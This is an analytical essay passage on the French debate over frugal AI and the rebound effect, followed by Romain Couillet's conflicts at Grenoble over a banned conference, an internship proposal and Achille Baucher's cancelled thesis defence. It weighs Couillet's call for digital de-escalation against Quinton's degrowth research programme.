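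The Tanzanian decision tree would fit this description well, so Couillet's claim that frugal AI is an oxymoron doesn't work against AFNOR's version unless he gives up his own example.

A better objection is that the necessity test depends on who applies it. Caillon and Allauzen, of Université Paris Dauphine, define frugality by a fixed budget. That budget limits a single model, but not how many models people build or how often they use them. Only asking whether a system is needed can limit those numbers, and in a company the people who decide that may be the ones who want the system.

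Companies were not asking that question much in 2024. In the trade magazine article *IA frugale*, Deblock (2024) quotes Pierre Delort, president of a French association of IT directors, as saying that frugal AI came mostly from voluntary efforts and was not the big subject of the moment. Rémi Sabonnadiere, who runs an AI consultancy, said businesses did not consider the ecological impact of AI tools at all. The AFNOR document was only a few months old at the time, so these remarks describe the resistance it faced rather than its results.

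Inria and the French ecology ministry defended a broader programme in *Les principaux défis à relever pour favoriser la performance environnementale de l'IA* (2025), a position paper for that February's AI summit. They called it unrealistic to try to do without AI entirely, and proposed more efficient hardware and software, small specialised models, better data on AI's footprint, longer-lasting and recyclable equipment, and more recognition for frugal systems. On recognition they argued, much as Couillet's 2022 article had, that the usual performance tests favour large general systems and hide the strengths of specialised ones. They also cited an estimate that generative AI could produce 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste between 2020 and 2030, and that reuse and recycling could cut this by 16 to 86%.

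"Unrealistic" is a judgement about what society will accept, not about whether it would be better off with less AI. The position paper never mentions the rebound effect. Its contributors included employees of Google, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, alongside Luccioni and Trystram, though not all of them necessarily supported everything in it. It announced plans for a coalition to maximise AI's benefits while minimising its footprint, an aim that the Coalition for Sustainable AI now pursues. The coalition's corporate members have good reasons to reduce the energy each use consumes, but those that sell chips or AI services have little reason to want people to use AI less.

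In *Des fonctionnalités à coût maîtrisé ?* (2025), the Belgian researcher Viseur argued that alarming projections ignore how technologies mature. Companies first improve a product, then make it cheaper to produce, and finally simplify it. Viseur saw generative AI following this pattern because chips were scarce and providers struggled to make money even from paying subscribers. He cited a study of more than 400 language models, which found that their computing requirements halved about every eight months. To the objection that efficiency gains lead to more use, known as the rebound effect, he replied that growth in visitors to ChatGPT had slowed considerably after the first rush.

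Viseur's reply is weaker now than when he made it. His visitor figures left out people who reach the models through other software, and he acknowledged that users were moving on to more demanding tasks. He described use and resource consumption as decoupled, but this means only that consumption grows more slowly than use. Consumption can still grow a good deal, and he cited a forecast that data centres' electricity use would grow by about 15% a year. In his simplified simulation of a chatbot business, revenue covers the cost of training and running the model only above about 5.8 million monthly users. The pressure to cut costs that he relies on therefore also gives companies a strong reason to seek more users.

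Among the defenders, Trystram stands out because he signed both the 2021 and the 2022 papers. He kept working on AI's footprint, compared tools for measuring energy use, and told Deblock that his team had contributed to the AFNOR document. Much of his research is on edge computing, which processes data near their source instead of sending everything to a distant data centre. This can save energy, but Inria warns in its position paper that AI on phones and other devices may lead people to replace them sooner.

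Couillet accepts the rebound argument. In CNRS News' *The challenges of frugal AI* (2023), he said optimisation can reduce the energy impact of major digital platforms by up to 30 to 40%, but growing use offsets the gains. A 40% saving disappears once use rises by two-thirds. He concluded that it was necessary to question the whole model and decide which practices people really need. In 2024 he told Deblock that nobody can separate a service from the need for it, and that designers should try to understand rebound before they build.

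Trystram and Couillet therefore disagree mainly about whether standards and measurement can help limit use, and less about efficiency. Trystram admitted that an IT director under pressure from managers and customers would find it hard to question whether a project is needed. He said the director could at least practise green AI by choosing an efficient data centre and compressing the model. If companies do only this, they will have adopted the part of his approach whose savings are most easily cancelled out by growing use.

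## Giving up digital technology, and the conflict in Grenoble

In 2023 Couillet still wanted people to decide which digital practices they really needed. When he wrote *Lisez la thèse !* on 20 June 2026, he no longer mentioned any worth keeping. He called for the closure of chip factories and data centres and an end to the waste of AI, and he described opposition to this "civilisational madness" as a moral and vital duty. He also endorsed the slogan "close the IMAG", the building where he has his office. He did not explicitly say that AI research should end, but it could hardly continue without chips, data centres or laboratories.

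Couillet calls the general aim digital de-escalation, the deliberate reduction of society's use of digital technology and its dependence on it. In 2021 he and his co-authors were willing to keep neural networks that were already trained, as long as they ran on light equipment. Those networks could be used for only a few years after the chip factories closed, because laptops and phones wear out. Even the Tanzanian decision tree would eventually stop being updated.

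His reasons had changed too. In the June text he wrote about miners in Congo, workers at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and children addicted to screens, as well as the damage to the planet. An AI system that prevented more carbon emissions than it caused would still need minerals and chips, so evidence of a net carbon saving would not resolve his objections. But the harms of mining, factory work and children's screen time all have narrower remedies, such as labour law or age limits. Couillet would have to explain why these cannot work, and he does not discuss them.

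He also gives no timetable, order of closure or exceptions. If every data centre closed, chatbots would stop working, but hospitals would also lose patient records. Sophie Quinton, the head of the degrowth team ADN, uses a more careful idea. In a talk in March 2026, Quinton quoted the economist Timothée Parrique's definition of degrowth as a planned and democratic reduction of production and consumption in rich countries, meant to ease environmental pressure and inequality while improving people's lives. Couillet also wants a reduction, but says much less about how to plan it or decide on it democratically.

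### Removal from a team, and an internship

The conflict with his employers began well before the thesis affair. In *Aux IArmes citoyens !* (2025), he complained about signs that had appeared on the office doors of his laboratory, LIG, and that threatened criminal penalties for entering without permission. He took them as evidence that the university was becoming more authoritarian and military.

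The next part of the story rests on Couillet's account alone, in *Éléphants numériques et tours d’ivoire*, a column from early 2026. His earlier column accusing Inria of childish greenwashing had displeased the institute's management. After an unpleasant meeting with his team leader, he writes, management got him excluded from his Inria-linked team. He stayed in the laboratory as a "free electron", and its directors called him in again to discuss what to do with him.

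Couillet says that his critics complained only about the form of his column and that nobody disputed its substance. He concludes that they would have preferred him to say nothing. He may be right, but an employer can object to ridicule without wanting silence, and colleagues have some reason to care how he writes about them. Without Inria's account, it is impossible to tell whether the column was the only reason for his removal.

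A few weeks later he advertised a master's internship, partly to show that he could propose something as well as criticise. The title included "deeds, not words", a slogan of the British suffragettes, and referred to practical means of opposing the "technomonde", his word for a world organised around technology. Students would study the history of resistance to technology, including sabotage, and connect it with current events. He presented this as more realistic than "beautiful utopias" such as a demonstration or a referendum. Seven students applied, some with passionate letters.

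The management of the computer science faculty then summoned Couillet. They said that many colleagues were worried, that the subject was not computer science, and that it matched nothing in the faculty's courses. Couillet replied that he taught exactly this subject in a 36-hour course to 30 students, all of whom approved of it. The director answered that millions of people had bought records by the pop singer Sheila and nobody had bought those of Georges Brassens, a far more admired songwriter. The director added that the faculty owed its students the computer science that the institution recognised.

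The director had a point about popularity, since 30 satisfied students do not make a subject part of computer science, but Couillet's reply was also about the curriculum. If the faculty already offered 36 hours on digital de-escalation, it could not easily claim that an internship on the same theme matched none of its teaching. It could have objected more narrowly to a public university offering training in opposition by practical means, which differs from teaching the history of such opposition. Couillet doesn't report whether anyone raised this objection, or whether any of the seven applicants got the internship.

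According to Couillet, the director also said that the end of digital technology was at least 500 or 1,000 years away. Couillet is certain that it cannot last 500 years. Neither man seems to have offered evidence. The date matters for what students should learn, because a course on doing without chips would prepare them for work if chips became scarce during their careers.

### The conference of January 2026

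On 22 January 2026, Couillet and some colleagues were due to hold a conference on the links between Grenoble's computer science laboratories and war. When he arrived at seven that morning, less than three hours before the start, the director of his laboratory was waiting with an order from the university's president, Yassine Lakhnech, banning the conference.

Couillet quotes some of the order's reasons for the ban. The order described guests as "activist collectives" with no connection to any scientific approach, called the conference likely to disturb public order, and named Couillet three times. These quotations make the ban better documented than the conversations he recalls from directors' offices, though he chose the extracts and wrote as an angry party to the dispute.

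He withdrew and went for a run in the hills. The others decided to meet outdoors, but it was raining and the security staff invited them in. About thirty people attended, and around a hundred researchers on their way to their offices passed a banner accusing the university of censorship. The event apparently went ahead without much disorder. Earlier that week, by Couillet's account, laboratory managers had told him that they would have applauded a conference on "dual technologies", which have both civilian and military uses. This dispute was also partly about wording, although people invited to discuss dual technologies might well expect a different conference from one about their own laboratories and war.

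### Achille Baucher's thesis

The most serious conflict concerned Achille Baucher, whose doctoral thesis on digital de-escalation Couillet supervised. Baucher was due to defend it on 1 June 2026. In France, doctoral students defend their finished thesis before a jury in public, after outside referees have reported on the manuscript. The university called off Baucher's defence at the last minute.

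In Couillet's summary, Baucher argues that digital technology speeds up the growth of industrial civilisation and therefore helps destroy the world. In one chapter, Baucher attacks online courses in research ethics, which Couillet counts as empty rituals along with the moral oath that new doctors take. In another, Baucher rejects green digital technology, arguing that nobody changes direction by staying on the same train. In a third, he goes from office to office in the IMAG building asking people what they do there, and finds researchers who adjust algorithms, publish the results, present them at a distant conference and start again.

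Couillet says the thesis contains nothing new, and reports that Baucher freely admits this. He means it as a criticism of universities that ignore what critics of technology have known for decades, but it is an awkward defence of a doctorate, which normally requires an original contribution. The visits to the offices might have supplied one, since a systematic study of what the 600 or so researchers in the IMAG think their work is for would be useful to people on every side of the argument. But Couillet describes the chapter as satire and doesn't mention how many people Baucher spoke to or how he recorded their answers.

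Couillet's texts give the university's reasons only in his own hostile wording. In *Science sans Bon Sens n’est que mort assurée*, he writes that the doctoral school for computer science used a failure to meet the canons of "techno-science" as a pretext. He also reports that, during the affair, some people said the manuscript was unscientific and had no references, while others said the school had a duty to make sure a computer science thesis was about computer science. These objections are independent, since a careful sociological study of a laboratory could be good science and still belong in another department.

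Moving to another department may not have been easy. Couillet describes Baucher as one of the politically committed researchers whom doctoral schools pass from one to the next because their work fits none of the official themes. If he is right, the objection about discipline could keep a subject out of every school without any of them judging its quality.

Couillet's main complaint is that the university overrode the unanimous opinion of the jury, the referees and the committee that had followed Baucher's work each year. The university probably had the formal power to refuse the defence. According to Université Grenoble Alpes' *Defending your thesis*, a guide from another of its doctoral schools, the president authorises a defence on the advice of the school's dean and in view of two favourable reports. Favourable reports are therefore necessary, but the wording doesn't make clear whether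 the president can refuse when both are favourable.

The same guide lets the supervisor appoint the jury and the referees, so their unanimity is a little less impressive. But the president has to validate the jury, and the national rules reproduced in a guide from Université de Poitiers (2026) require at least half its members to be professors or of equivalent rank. The yearly committee's role is harder to dismiss. Couillet reports that even some people who discussed the refusal thought the school should have warned Baucher earlier. Their criticism is fair whatever the manuscript's merits, because a student told in the second year that a thesis needs references can still add them.

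Couillet writes that after the press took up the story, Lakhnech went as far as denouncing possible foreign interference. Couillet joked that he and Baucher could only be Chinese agents. He does not quote the president or report any evidence Lakhnech may have offered, so his account is a poor basis for judging the accusation.

Baucher held an unofficial defence anyway, in front of about 150 people, though it could not confer a doctorate. Baucher ended it by chanting "close the IMAG!" to loud applause. When Couillet wrote on 20 June, the university's refusal still stood, although researchers and defenders of academic freedom had publicly supported Baucher.

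### Critics who also want less technology

Some of the criticism came from people who share much of Couillet's diagnosis. He mentions a blog post and places its author among supporters of degrowth who are too attached to science. He quotes the post's title, a question about why he is no longer a colleague, but none of its argument. The objections he does set out are that the thesis mocks and insults colleagues, and that it reads as a polemic rather than serious work.

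He replies that the tone is deliberate, because a writer has to stir readers' emotions even at the risk of putting them off. In his own experience, provocation seems to have worked better for gathering supporters than for persuading the researchers whose work he wants to stop. He and others once put up about a dozen posters in the IMAG inviting people to an afternoon discussion of the destruction of children by screens. The weather was fine and the meeting was just outside the door, but only one colleague came. His course and the unofficial defence drew far more people, many of whom presumably agreed with him already.

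Quinton and her team take a different approach to a similar subject. ADN aims to create a research programme on digital technology from the standpoint of degrowth. It assumes that economic growth is unlikely to be separated from environmental damage, and that a transition to a desirable society without growth is possible. Quinton concludes from these premises that scientists have a moral responsibility to study degrowth as a strategy. Readers need to accept much less to agree with this than to agree with Couillet's programme. Someone who thinks there is only a modest chance that degrowth will be necessary could still want researchers to find out how it might work.

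She calls computing under degrowth "undone science", a sociologists' term for research that goes unfunded or ignored although social movements think it worthwhile. One of her examples is the computer scientist Florence Maraninchi's question of why software designers value the ability to grow but not the ability to shrink. The team's doctoral students work on farmers' dependence on digital infrastructure, logistics for local food, and the place of digital technology in a post-growth society. Ludmila Courtillat--Piazza studies what would happen if operators stopped replacing mobile phone base stations, using stochastic geometry, a standard mathematical tool for analysing networks with randomly placed parts.

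That thesis is about digital de-escalation by almost any definition, and it is plainly computer science. It suggests that the subject alone did not cause Baucher's thesis to fail, and that the form and the attack on the institution mattered more. The comparison is limited because ADN's students had not yet defended their work when Quinton spoke, and because a computer science laboratory can more easily accept a question about base stations than a demand that it close.

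Quinton gave her talk almost three months before the planned defence and did not mention Couillet. She advised colleagues to go through peer review as far as possible, and warned against both leaving decisions to experts and treating all opinions as equal. She thought scientists should inform public debate and society's choices. Couillet thinks the debate has gone on long enough and regards critical teams like hers as greenwashing.

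### Can common sense replace scientific method?

In *Science sans Bon Sens*, Couillet examines the standard by which people judged the thesis. He argues that science supplied the knowledge behind nuclear weapons, petrochemicals, microelectronics and AI, and that without them the planet would probably not be in such danger. Scientific method did nothing to prevent this because it doesn't address what research is for. An engineer can test a military drone's vision system impeccably and satisfy every reviewer without having to consider whether anyone should build the drone.

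Couillet is right that a method for establishing facts does not determine which facts researchers look for. Quinton makes nearly the same point when she says that social values enter research with the choice of subject, and she quotes the philosopher Aurélien Berlan's argument that scientists who think their work is neutral mainly help to preserve the existing order. But she wants researchers to discuss their values openly and still submit their results to their peers, while Couillet wants to stop treating the scientific method as sacred and rely on what he calls Common Sense.

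This creates a problem for his ecological case. He lists the holes in the ozone layer among the damage that science caused and then tried to repair. Those holes were invisible, so scientists needed instruments to find them, and chemists traced them to gases that had seemed harmless. The build-up of carbon dioxide is also invisible, and only measurement could supply the emissions figures in his 2021 paper. A reader who gives up the usual ways of checking such figures has no good reason to trust his over Microsoft's.

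Couillet could answer that he needs fewer figures now, because anyone can see a mine or a child who won't put down a phone and judge these things wrong without a laboratory. That answer would cover part of his June text, but not the "global biological annihilation" on which he bases the urgency of closing everything. Knowing that species are disappearing worldwide depends on ecologists counting them with methods others can repeat.

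His description of Common Sense also includes much of what he rejects. It covers activists' investigations, which he says are sometimes more reliable than those of scientists or companies, and constant criticism, including self-criticism. Finding out whose investigation is more reliable requires comparing the evidence, which is ordinary scientific practice. The missing citations in Baucher's thesis matter for the same reason. Couillet says the text is full of references to Jacques Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Günther Anders for anyone who has read them. Readers who haven't cannot check whether Baucher represents them fairly, and they include most of the computer scientists he is trying to reach.

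Other scientists warned Couillet that without science only arbitrary authority would remain. He replied that Donald Trump and his allies like science, including AI and petrochemistry, and object only to the fields that produce inconvenient truths. This is a convincing description of selective hostility, but climate science is one of those fields, and its defence against a hostile government is that other people can check its results. Couillet also argues that states and companies already steer research with their money, which is a reason to change who pays for it and who chooses the subjects.

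Quinton's talk included a case in which people did ask what research was for, and answered with evidence. Researchers at the University of California had developed a mechanical tomato harvester and tougher tomatoes that it could handle. The machines cost more than $50,000 each and suited only large farms. Quinton quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who reports that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. The researchers had not intended these effects, but they had not concerned themselves with the consequences either. Critics could make a far stronger case against them with these figures than with ridicule. Couillet could fairly reply that most of the growers were already gone when lawyers for the farm workers sued the university.
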